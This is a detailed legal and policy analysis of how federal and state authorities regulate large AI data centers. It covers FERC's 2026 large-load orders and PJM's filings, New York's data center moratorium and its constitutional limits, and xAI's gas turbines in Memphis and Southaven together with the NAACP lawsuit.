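On 18 June 2026 FERC issued "show cause" orders requiring each of the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend its existing rules for large loads or propose better ones. The orders did not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). But Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

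In PJM's territory, a developer asks the local transmission owner for a connection, and each owner has its own procedures. The owner then plans any new local lines, and PJM checks only that they will not harm the wider system. FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff was unjust and unreasonable because it had no clear rules for studying large loads.

FERC claimed exclusive authority over that study, in which engineers determine whether the transmission system can carry the power and what new equipment it needs. FERC reasoned that the study directly affects rates it must keep reasonable, because the study determines which upgrades the owner builds and the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Supreme Court accepted that FERC's power over practices affecting rates covers only those that affect them directly. Without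 that limit, FERC could claim authority over almost anything that changes the demand for electricity, including a county's zoning.

FERC suggested that the new rules cover customers of 50 MW or more that connect above 69 kilovolts. It also proposed a nonrefundable application fee, disclosure of duplicate requests, and equipment that would let PJM disconnect a large load remotely in an emergency. Engineers would have to finish each study within 60 to 90 days.

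That deadline would have affected AEP Ohio's 28-month freeze. A utility whose lines are full would have to tell the developer within 90 days what new lines the project needs. Building them could still take years, but the utility could not put off the study.

FERC also recognized that states keep authority over the terms of retail sales, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the data center. It left open the other jurisdictional questions, including whether the physical connection falls under federal jurisdiction. White & Case notes that FERC also kept the Energy Department's rulemaking open for possible action in areas without a regional grid operator, such as much of the Southeast.

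### Costs that cross state lines

The June orders also exposed a weakness in state tariffs like AEP Ohio's. A minimum bill protects the utility's other retail customers if a data center uses less power than it promised. It gives less protection to customers elsewhere in PJM, who also help pay for the largest regional lines. PJM divides half the cost of such a line among its zones by peak demand and the other half by how much each zone uses the line. If PJM builds one for Ohio data centers that are never built, households in New Jersey could pay part of the cost.

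The Kansas utility commission told FERC about the same problem in its own region. The commission's large-load plan protects retail customers from the costs of local lines, but not from the costs of a regional expansion planned for data centers that are never built. FERC therefore suggested a standard contract that would make the supplier responsible for the upgrades its large customer requires.

States would still decide how to divide the supplier's costs among retail customers. FERC also proposed that PJM publish the cost of upgrades for large loads in a searchable database, so that state commissions can see which costs to assign to data centers. A commission could use this information to justify a higher minimum bill.

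### PJM's plan to cut some data centers first

On 13 August 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve an Interim Resource Adequacy Service, which would let a data center connect before the region had enough power plants to serve it, but would also let PJM reduce the center's supply early in a shortage. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains that PJM could cut only the part of a customer's demand not matched by new capacity. If a 1 GW campus brought 600 MW of new capacity, PJM could cut the remaining 400 MW.

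The rule would have applied only to new large loads that PJM could not serve under its "1-in-10" standard, according to PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy Executive Summary* (2026). The standard aims to limit blackouts caused by a lack of supply to about one in ten years. PJM would have cut power to data centers subject to the rule before calling on customers who are paid to reduce their use. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* lists forced blackouts for ordinary customers several steps later.

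On 9 October FERC accepted PJM's registry of large loads, which lets the grid operator track where they are. It rejected PJM's curtailment plan and its rules for bringing new capacity. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, FERC objected that PJM would be telling states and local utilities which customers to cut off and how to set rates.

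PJM had tried to leave the states a role by having local utilities coordinate the cuts with state officials and letting states manage how customers shared the retail costs. But PJM would still have made the main decision, that new large users lose power first. FERC also said the plan might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A likely reason is that an older data center of the same size would have kept its normal service.

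FERC Commissioner David Rosner thinks data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers. He told Utility Dive that state regulators need to set "clear rules", and that utilities should apply them only after calling on customers who have volunteered to cut their use. PJM's plan would have reversed that order. The October ruling therefore leaves each state free to decide whether data centers should lose power first.

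Michigan's commission has made the Saline Township campus, which is outside PJM, the first to lose power when the grid must shed load. A PJM state could adopt a similar rule for every large data center. When PJM told a local utility how much load to shed, the utility would follow the state's rule in deciding whose power to cut.

Such a rule would protect households without doing much to stop training. The auction target includes a reserve, so missing it does not mean PJM will be short every day. A data center might lose power on a few very hot or cold days and run normally for the rest of the year. Frequent shortages would disrupt training more, but the data center would still have its connection.

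| Decision about a large data center | Who makes it in PJM's territory |
|---|---|
| Whether the land can be used for it | Local government, under state law |
| Who may sell it power, and at what retail price | State |
| Whether the transmission system can carry its power | Transmission owner and PJM, under FERC's rules |
| How transmission costs are divided among suppliers | FERC |
| How those costs are divided among retail customers | State |
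| Whether it loses power before other retail customers in a shortage | State |
| Whether it may physically connect to a transmission line | Unsettled |

### The grid operators' November filings

PJM answered the June order on 16 November. It proposed to study new data centers and power plants together in a 12-month process, well over FERC's suggested limit of 90 days. PJM argues the process should be twice as fast as its current one, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so developers who apply then would probably wait until late 2028 for results.

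PJM also proposed three transmission services for customers who can limit their use of the grid. An interim service would let a data center connect before all the necessary transmission upgrades are ready, if it agrees to interruptions. Another would reserve a fixed amount of firm service, which suits a campus that generates much of its own power. The third would provide power only when the grid has spare capacity.

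Customers on these services must be able to reduce their use within five minutes, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after one failure and end it after a second. A training operator can save its progress and shut down quickly, but a campus with no other source of power could be idle for the whole suspension.

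These interruptions have a stronger legal basis than the August plan. Under the new services, a customer agrees to limits on its use of transmission lines in exchange for an earlier or cheaper connection, and FERC has clear authority over the terms of transmission service. The August plan would have imposed cuts because the region had too few power plants, and it would have ranked retail customers against one another, which is a matter for the states.

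PJM would also limit how much a campus can subtract from its reported demand by using its own generators. Holland & Knight puts the cap at 50 MW, with some exemptions. A 1,000 MW campus with 900 MW of on-site power could currently count as a 100 MW customer. Under the proposal, it would count as a 950 MW customer unless it chose one of the new limited services. Most new campuses could therefore no longer use on-site power to avoid PJM's rules for large loads while connected to the grid.

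ISO New England would require large customers that want firm service to bring new power supply. FERC will have to decide whether this avoids the problems it found in PJM's rules on new capacity. California's grid operator would instead leave local utilities in charge of connections.

The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, would limit how much other customers pay for a data center's upgrades. The limit is $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. Any campus above 50 MW reaches the $25 million limit, so a gigawatt campus would pay for nearly all of an expensive upgrade. The operator also proposed a cheaper service that would cut a customer's power to zero whenever the local price rose above $25 per megawatt-hour. That would suit a company with flexible work or its own generators, but not a campus that needs to train around the clock.

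PJM has asked FERC to decide by mid-March 2027. Until then, its proposals do not bind developers.

### Whether a state could refuse every large load

A state commission in PJM's territory would probably need a new state law before it could order utilities not to serve any new customer above 100 MW, because utilities have a duty to serve. Even then, a developer could argue that the Federal Power Act preempts, or overrides, the order. FERC did not address a rule like this in June, but both sides could use its reasoning.

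The state would argue that it is regulating a retail sale. FERC acknowledges that states control the terms of retail sales and who may make them, so a state should also be able to bar all sales to a 1 GW customer. Without a lawful seller, no supplier would need PJM to carry power to the site. The developer could not easily solve this by asking FERC for its own transmission service, because section 212(h) of the Federal Power Act forbids FERC to order transmission directly to a retail consumer. Under PJM's tariff, a retail customer can buy that service only if state law requires utilities to offer it or the transmission owner offers it voluntarily.

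Even a voluntary offer might not help, because the data center would still need someone to sell it power. Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* similarly says that developers of data centers beside power plants must still follow state laws that give utilities exclusive territories. If the developer built its own plant, it would need permits from the same state.

The developer would answer that the state is in effect deciding who may use the interstate grid. Its supplier is already a transmission customer, and PJM's tariff lets that supplier request service for a new site. FERC has exclusive authority over the terms of that service and over the study of whether the lines can carry the power. A state cannot take over those decisions by addressing its order to the retail utility. The threshold would support this argument, since a limit based on megawatts looks like a judgment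 about what the grid can handle. The developer could add that the order would exclude even a campus willing to pay for every upgrade it needed.

The Supreme Court's decisions suggest that the state's purpose and method would both matter. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), Maryland had the authority to encourage a new power plant, but the Court struck down its program for doing so because the program changed the price the plant received in PJM's FERC-approved wholesale auction. In *ONEOK v. Learjet* (2015), a natural gas case, the Court asked whether state law was aimed at the federally regulated market or at matters left to the states.

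A commission would therefore have the best chance if it limited retail sales to protect other customers from high bills or a shortage of power plants. Its case would be much weaker if it allowed the sale but told the utility not to request transmission, or if it refused the sale on the grounds that the interstate lines were full. FERC could answer that PJM and the transmission owner must make that judgment under the federal tariff. The state's case would be weaker still if FERC accepted the Energy Department's view that the physical connection is also under federal jurisdiction.

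In states with retail competition, such as Ohio, an order that only stopped the local utility from selling power would leave a data center free to buy from a competing supplier. The legislature would also have to bar those suppliers from serving large customers and bar the utility from delivering their power. A ban on delivery would be easier to challenge than a ban on sales because it comes closer to regulating transmission.

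The Federal Power Act is much less likely to override a county's refusal to rezone farmland. That decision concerns land use, and FERC expressly left the siting and construction of data centers to the states.

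## New York: a statewide pause compared with a ban on training

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for new data centers of 50 MW or more, making New York the first state with such a moratorium. Almost six weeks earlier the legislature had passed a stricter bill, which she had neither signed nor vetoed by early December. Both measures apply to data centers above a set electricity demand, and neither singles out AI training. A state ban on frontier training itself would be harder to defend, especially if Congress took over regulating AI safety.

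### The bill and the executive order

The Responsible Data Center Development Act passed the Senate 44–16 and the Assembly 102–39 on 4 June, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. For one year, it would bar the Department of Environmental Conservation, which handles air and water permits, from approving any data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more.

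The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) exempts changes to existing permits, renewals, and data centers that start construction by the date the moratorium takes effect. It also exempts facilities that a public research institution controls and uses for research. The Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, objects in *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)* that it is "very unclear" which projects the moratorium would cover.

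Other parts of the bill are permanent. A developer would have to hold a public hearing in a host community at least three months before the department approved a large data center. Utilities would have to create separate electric and water rates that charge large data centers the full cost of serving them. BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) adds that data centers would have to use 90 percent renewable energy by 2040.

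Hochul's measure, Executive Order 62, is narrower. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the department must hold any application for a discretionary permit that it had not found complete before 14 July. Developers can still get approvals that officials must grant by right, such as registrations, and towns and counties can still approve data centers.

| | Bill passed in June | Executive Order 62 |
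|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Approvals on hold | All approvals from the environmental department | Its discretionary approvals only |
| Projects already under way | Exempt if construction has started | Exempt if the application was complete |
| Exempt uses | Research at public institutions | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care |
| End of the pause | One year after it takes effect | When the state finishes an environmental study |
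| In force in early December | No | Yes |

A frontier campus is far above both thresholds, so the exemptions matter more than the difference between 20 and 50 MW. Under the order, a company could claim that training an experimental model is research. Davis Polk gives quantum computing and biomedical research as examples of exempt research, which suggests the exemption is meant more for scientific work than for commercial AI. The company would also have to show that research was the site's main use, which would be difficult if the same chips served paying users.

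The bill covers only data centers that receive or have requested electric, gas or water service from a utility or municipality, or have caused one to spend money on providing it. A campus that bought gas directly from an interstate pipeline and pumped its own water might fall outside the definition.

National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* notes that the order has no fixed deadline, although Hochul expects the pause to last about a year. The bill's pause, by contrast, would end after one year, but the department would have 18 months from the date the bill became law to finish its report on data centers. Developers could therefore get permits before the state had the findings meant to guide new rules.

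The order affects a large amount of proposed capacity. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to New York's grid, with more than 8 GW of that requested in 2025. The order does not stop them from seeking local approval. In WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026), Johanna Bock, who opposes a possible 270 MW project in the town of Lysander, pointed out that the governor could also revoke the order at any time.

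### Whether a governor can order the pause alone

The legislature created these permits and can suspend them by passing a law. A governor has less freedom. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down an executive order that required many state employees to disclose their finances, because the legislature had not authorized it. In *Clark v. Cuomo* (1985), the same court allowed a governor to have state agencies help people register to vote, which was consistent with a policy the legislature had already adopted.

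Hochul can cite the State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA), New York's counterpart to the environmental-review law that held up Rucci's project in Imperial County. Her order uses the SEQRA process to prepare a generic environmental impact statement, which studies a class of projects together. National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* concludes that the pause also temporarily bars SEQRA reviews of individual data centers. A developer could argue that the power to study projects together does not include the power to suspend individual reviews.

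New York's Uniform Procedures Act would help the developer. It sets deadlines for the environmental department to decide whether an application is complete and then to rule on it. If the department misses the deadline for a ruling, the applicant can demand one, and generally receives the permit automatically if the department still does not answer within five working days. An executive order alone cannot suspend those deadlines.

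The order avoids the worst of this conflict because it exempts complete applications. An application that needs environmental review normally becomes complete only after the agency accepts a draft impact statement or finds that the project will have no significant effect. Pausing the review therefore delays the start of the deadline for a ruling. A judge might accept a year's delay but be less patient if the state's study ran late. A developer who won in court would usually get an order requiring the department to process the application, and the department could still refuse the permit.

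No developer appears to have sued over the order. The industry has some reason to tolerate it, because the bill would be worse and a successful lawsuit could encourage Governor Hochul to sign it. In WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026), Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, called the governor's position "pretty moderate".

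### The unsigned bill and Maine's veto

Hochul said in May that she was not considering a "flat-out moratorium". By October she had made her own moratorium a centerpiece of her reelection campaign, which she won, but had taken no position on the bill. The bill had not yet reached her desk on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). She has until the end of the year to decide on it, according to *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (WAMC, 2026).

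The governor may sign the bill in exchange for changes. Assemblyman Bill Conrad, who voted for it, told BTPM that he expected her to seek amendments. WAMC notes that she weakened another technology bill, the RAISE Act on AI regulation, before signing it. If she vetoes this one, an override would take 42 votes in the Senate and 100 in the Assembly, and the bill received at least that many in June. But the current legislature's term ends on 31 December, so a late veto would leave almost no time for an override vote.

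The negotiations also cover local benefits, which Hochul's administration suggests should be worth $1 million for each megawatt a data center demands. At that rate, a 1 GW campus would provide $1 billion, nearly as much as its minimum charges over 12 years under AEP Ohio's tariff. The rate is about 100 times what Related Digital promised per megawatt in local payments around Saline Township.

Maine came close to adopting the first statewide moratorium. Its legislature passed L.D. 307, which would have paused data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027 (Higgins, *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the 18-month measure in April (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). She objected that it did not exempt a project in Jay, a town whose paper mill had closed in 2023.

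Maine's lawmakers could have met that objection by exempting projects that reuse closed industrial sites. Exempting only the Jay project would have invited an equal protection claim like DC BLOX's in Nashville, though the hope of replacing lost jobs in a mill town would probably have been a rational basis for the exemption.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has inferred from that power a limit on state laws that applies even when Congress has not acted. Under this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, a state law that discriminates against business from other states is almost always invalid. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), for example, the Court struck down New Jersey's ban on waste from other states.

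New York's pause treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would have to rely on the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which is more lenient toward the state. In that case, Bruce Church grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them in California, 31 miles away. Arizona ordered the company to pack them before they left the state so that buyers would know where they came from. The company would have had to build a new packing plant for about $200,000.

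Under *Pike*, courts uphold an even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." Arizona lost because the benefit to its growers' reputation was too small to justify forcing a company to build a plant in the state.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small enclosures. Californians import almost all their pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that a state law is nearly always invalid if in practice it controls business in other states.

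The producers also lost under *Pike*, but the justices disagreed about why. Four thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Justice Barrett thought they had, but she and two of those four concluded that judges could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. The other six justices would still let courts balance burdens against benefits, so a data center developer can still bring a *Pike* claim.

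New York's pause should easily pass the Commerce Clause test. It is meant to protect New Yorkers from the higher bills, water shortages and noise that a building in the state would cause. The burden is that developers have to wait or build in another state. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court held that the clause protects the interstate market, not particular companies. New York would have a harder time defending a later rule requiring developers to hire state residents, because that would favor them over workers from elsewhere.

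If New York banned anyone from using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a single model within the state, the law would treat all companies alike, as a statewide pause would, but its local benefit would be harder to show. A pause that sends a 500 MW data center to Ohio keeps it from drawing water from a New York town. But a dangerous model trained in Ohio could harm New Yorkers as easily as one trained in Buffalo. If the ban only moved the training run to another state, New York could hardly claim that it had made its residents safer.

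The ban would probably survive a court challenge, because a company that can easily train elsewhere bears only a small burden. New York could also say that it did not want its land and power used to create something dangerous, much as Californians did not want to support cruel farming. A developer might have a better argument if it ran one training job across campuses in several states, as Microsoft has arranged to do. It could compare the network to interstate trucking, where the Supreme Court has struck down safety rules that conflicted with those of other states, as in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). But New York's ban would affect only the computers in New York, and the company could leave them out of the run.

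A ban on offering any model in New York that was trained above the limit, wherever the training took place, would put much more pressure on developers. It would closely resemble California's pork law, because it would set a condition for selling a product inside the state. *Ross* therefore supports New York's position. The local benefit would also be clearer, since the ban would keep the models away from New Yorkers. But the burden would be larger, because a company might have to block New York users or train a separate model for them, and a court could weigh that burden under *Pike*.

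New York would be least likely to succeed if it forbade companies with offices in the state to train frontier models in Texas. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court did not approve a state law that directly regulates what people do in another state, and training in Texas need not be connected to a sale in New York.

### What federal law would displace

Congress can preempt state law expressly, or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. A state law also gives way if it conflicts with a federal one. Each kind of preemption requires a valid federal law, usually a statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes. Congress has not passed a statute that covers the safety of frontier training.

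President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, opposes much state regulation of AI but treats data centers separately. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the president's advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt them. The advisers were told not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on AI computing and data center infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms. New York's building pause fits the exemption for infrastructure laws much better than a ban on training would.

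The order does not itself preempt either kind of law. The task force can sue New York, but it would have to show that the state law violated the Constitution or an existing federal statute, not just the president's policy.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, would override some state rules on frontier AI. It will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it. The effect of such a law on New York's pause would depend on how Congress writes the preemption clause. A clause limited to rules on how companies develop or test models would void a ban on training but not a limit on building permits.

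A clause that overrode every state law "relating to" AI would be harder to interpret. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court read those words broadly in a statute on airline prices and services. In *New York State Conference of Blue Cross v. Travelers* (1995), it read similar words in an employee benefits law more narrowly and let New York keep hospital charges that affected benefit plans only indirectly. New York would argue that a permit rule also affects AI only indirectly, but this argument would be weaker if the rule covered only buildings that house AI chips.

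Congress could also weaken the building pause through a law that does not mention AI. On 19 November protesters gathered at the Brooklyn office of House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries to oppose a federal permitting bill, according to El Diario NY's *Vecinos de Brooklyn piden a Hakeem Jeffries frenar la reforma* (2026). They wanted New York to keep its power to refuse certification to federally permitted projects that may harm water quality. Losing that power would make it easier to build a data center that needs a federal permit, but would not affect a ban on training.

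### When the reason for a moratorium matters

Some New York officials oppose data centers because of AI itself. State Senator Rachel May told the Syracuse audience in November that the buildings serve a technology that "we cannot control" and that will probably put millions of people out of work. A developer might cite such remarks as evidence that the state's concern about electricity is a pretext.

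The Supreme Court considered a similar accusation in *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). In 1976 California had barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government regulates radiation safety, while states decide whether they need a plant and whether it is worth the cost. Two utilities argued that California was really regulating safety.

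The Court agreed that federal law would preempt a moratorium based on fear of radiation. But it accepted California's explanation that, without a place to send the waste, a plant could become unpredictably expensive or have to shut down. The justices declined to search for a hidden motive, partly because legislators often vote for the same bill for different reasons. They also saw little point in striking down the law, since California could still refuse to build plants on economic grounds.

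In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company challenged a Virginia law that barred it from mining the largest known uranium deposit in the United States. Federal regulators oversee the processing of uranium ore and the radioactive waste it leaves, but not mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining because it feared the processing and waste that would follow. Virginia won 6–3. Justice Gorsuch and two others thought courts should not investigate why a state regulated an activity that Congress had left to the states.

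Three other justices agreed that Virginia should win but did not join Gorsuch's discussion of motive. The three dissenters would have held the ban preempted if its purpose was to protect people from radiation in the later stages. A state's purpose can therefore still matter, at least when its law directly regulates something the federal government also controls.

These cases only partly fit AI. A state's motive mattered in them because Congress had already taken over the regulation of nuclear safety. Congress has not done so for AI, so New York could openly say that it was pausing data centers or banning training because frontier models are dangerous, and that motive would not cause either law to be preempted.

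If Congress took over the regulation of AI safety, New York's pause would be well placed to survive a preemption challenge. The June bill has no findings section, and the report it requires covers electricity, water, land, pollution, waste and public subsidies. DLA Piper's *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026) reports that an earlier three-year bill rested on similar concerns, including energy strain and greenhouse gas emissions. May's remark came five months after the June vote and represents one legislator's view. Under *Pacific Gas*, it should carry little weight against the bill's text.

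A governor's words could count for more, because she alone signs an executive order. Hochul has mostly kept to local harms. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) reports that she spoke of utility bills, water and noise when she signed the order. A state that copied Senator Bernie Sanders's federal bill would have much more trouble in court, because its motive would be written into the law. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* quotes the bill's purpose, which is to halt construction until Congress protects the public "from the dangers of artificial intelligence".

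A rule's design can also reveal its purpose. If a state defended a pause as a way to save electricity but blocked 500 MW data centers that train models and allowed 500 MW data centers that run them for users, a judge would have good reason to doubt the explanation, because both draw the same power. A rule tied to megawatts or gallons of water is easier to defend.

Officials' motives could cause legal trouble even without a federal AI law, because a developer might claim that training a model, or publishing what it produces, is speech. Courts have not settled whether training counts as speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, since the law was not aimed at books. Justice O'Connor added that the case would be different if officials had used the law as a pretext to close a store for what it sold.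 A developer could cite that warning if officials used a water rule to stop a model they disliked.

Officials who decide individual permits have the least freedom to cite AI as a reason for their decisions. Under *Scherbyn v. Wayne-Finger Lakes BOCES* (1991), New York courts judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave for it. If the environmental department refused an air permit because AI was dangerous, a judge could annul the refusal, and the state's lawyers could not defend the refusal by arguing later that the generators would also pollute too much. The department would have to decide again on the grounds in the permit law.

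## Memphis and Southaven: xAI's clusters and on-site power

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its first training cluster, Colossus, in a former Memphis factory in 2024. Its second, Colossus 2, had about 946 MW of computing by June 2026. The company, now part of SpaceX, powered both with gas turbines that had no air permits. In October 2026 a federal judge held that the turbines serving Colossus 2 did not qualify for the exemption that Mississippi regulators had given them. No order to switch them off had followed by late November, and by 1 December the campus also had a grid connection.

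### A former factory in Memphis

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the first project in June 2024, to general surprise, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. xAI put its computers in a disused Electrolux appliance factory in an industrial park. IBTimes UK's *xAI's Colossus 2 AI Goes Gigawatt‑Scale* quotes the company as saying it built the cluster in 122 days after being told the work would take 24 months. xAI doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

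xAI could move this quickly because it chose a factory that already had industrial zoning. It needed no rezoning, so the city council had no vote like the one in Saline Township. The conversion did need building permits, but those are not discretionary.

Electricity was scarcer because Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city-owned utility, could supply only about 8 MW at first and about 50 MW after an upgrade that summer. MLGW buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation whose board must approve any load above 100 MW. The board approved 150 MW in November 2024, and IBTimes UK gives the same figure for Colossus at full capacity. No state commission reviewed the supply, because Tennessee's commission does not regulate TVA or city-owned utilities.

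xAI still needed a new substation, on which it was spending $35 million, and it used gas turbines to cover the shortfall. It began running them in 2024 under an exemption that allowed them to operate without a permit for 364 days. By June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, put the number at up to 35. The company's application to the Shelby County Health Department covered only 15.

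The NAACP then gave notice that it would sue. xAI removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Opponents appealed, but the county's air pollution board upheld the permit 6–1 in December 2025 because it considered the dispute moot. The only account of that vote is in *Primary documents*, an unsigned online compilation, so it is less certain than the rest. By the time of the vote, the turbines had powered Colossus for the months when xAI was waiting for grid power.

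Water supply gave Memphis little control over the opening of Colossus. Tucson could refuse Project Blue because the site lay outside the city, but the Memphis factory was inside MLGW's service area. xAI promised an $80 million plant that would recycle wastewater for industrial cooling, to reduce demand on the aquifer that supplies MLGW's drinking water. In June 2025, Colossus was already running, but xAI still described the plant as a future project. The city would have needed a binding agreement before xAI installed the chips to ensure that the site used recycled water from the first day.

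### Turbines across the state line

xAI built Colossus 2 in south Memphis but put its generators about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. A subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the Southaven land in July 2025. On 25 July xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that the company planned to generate power there with portable gas turbines. MDEQ replied on 29 July that it considered them "mobile". The first three were on site by 1 August, a week after Mayo's email, according to exhibits described in the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026).

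Eighteen turbines stood there by the end of October, with about 400 MW of combined capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had about 239 MW of computing that month, or roughly 290 to 360 MW including cooling and other equipment. The turbines could therefore have supplied the whole campus, although thermal images from 31 October confirmed only nine of them running.

By early January there were 27 turbines, with a capacity of at least 495 MW. Regulators' emails showed 59 by July, twice the number xAI had admitted (Stanciuc 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). At the end of July, the company agreed to remove 69. If the later turbines were as large on average as the first 27, the 69 could produce about 1,265 MW, roughly what a campus with 946 MW of computing needs.

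| Date | Construction and power | Permits, objections and rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Colossus opens with turbines and limited grid power | xAI relies on the 364-day exemption |
| June–July 2025 | Up to 35 turbines at Colossus | NAACP threatens to sue; county permits 15 turbines |
| August–December 2025 | xAI installs 27 turbines in Southaven | MDEQ has said they need no permit |
| January–March 2026 | The 27 turbines remain on site | EPA rejects the exemption; NAACP threatens a second suit; Mississippi permits 41 permanent turbines |
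| April–June 2026 | Colossus 2 reaches about 946 MW | NAACP sues and requests an injunction; Justice Department seeks dismissal |
| July–August 2026 | Turbine count reaches 69; xAI shuts down the first 11 | xAI and MDEQ agree on removal |
| October 2026 | Some turbines run under a five-month extension | Judge refuses both requests to dismiss the suit |
| November–1 December 2026 | TVA connects Colossus 2 to its grid | Mississippi board upholds the permit for the permanent turbines |

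### Whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a major stationary source of pollution. DeSoto County officially meets federal air standards, so a plant like this counts as major there if it has the potential to emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The applicant must model the effect on local air and install the best available controls, and the public can comment.

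The NAACP estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold. It estimated that the enlarged plant could emit more than 5,000 tons a year. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, which aggravates asthma. The court has not tested these estimates, but the plant would exceed the threshold even if the first estimate were several times too high.

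MDEQ exempted the turbines because each would "remain affixed to a portable unit (i.e., a flatbed trailer)", DeSoto County News reported. It also treated them as temporary because they would operate for no more than 12 months. xAI told the court that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources. SELC attorney Patrick Anderson replied that the exception usually covers much smaller machines, such as a generator towed behind a car.

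The NAACP argued that the site looked permanent. xAI had laid concrete pads, installed transformers and gas lines, and fitted some turbines with exhaust stacks about three stories high. The NAACP also pointed out that Mississippi's rules exempt mobile sources but not temporary ones. An existing federal emission standard also supported its case, because it treats a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle.

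On 15 January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a final rule requiring air permits for gas turbines even when they are portable or temporary. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, includes thermal footage of unpermitted turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks later. Earthjustice represents the NAACP with the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC). The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) continued to hold that the turbines did not need permits.

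In March the state's permit board approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Hundreds of residents had attended the hearings, and everyone who spoke opposed the plant, according to HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026). MDEQ's spokesperson said the draft permit met every legal and technical requirement, which is the test an air regulator has to apply.

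### The lawsuit

The NAACP gave notice in February and sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction because the company had added more turbines, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*.

The federal government sided with xAI. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on 15 June, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations. It also claimed that the executive branch could end a private suit to enforce the Clean Air Act, because enforcing federal law is the executive's job.

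Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused on 19 October to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress had allowed individuals to sue even when federal and state officials decline to enforce the act, as quoted in Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). She also considered the government's national security concerns irrelevant to its motion, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

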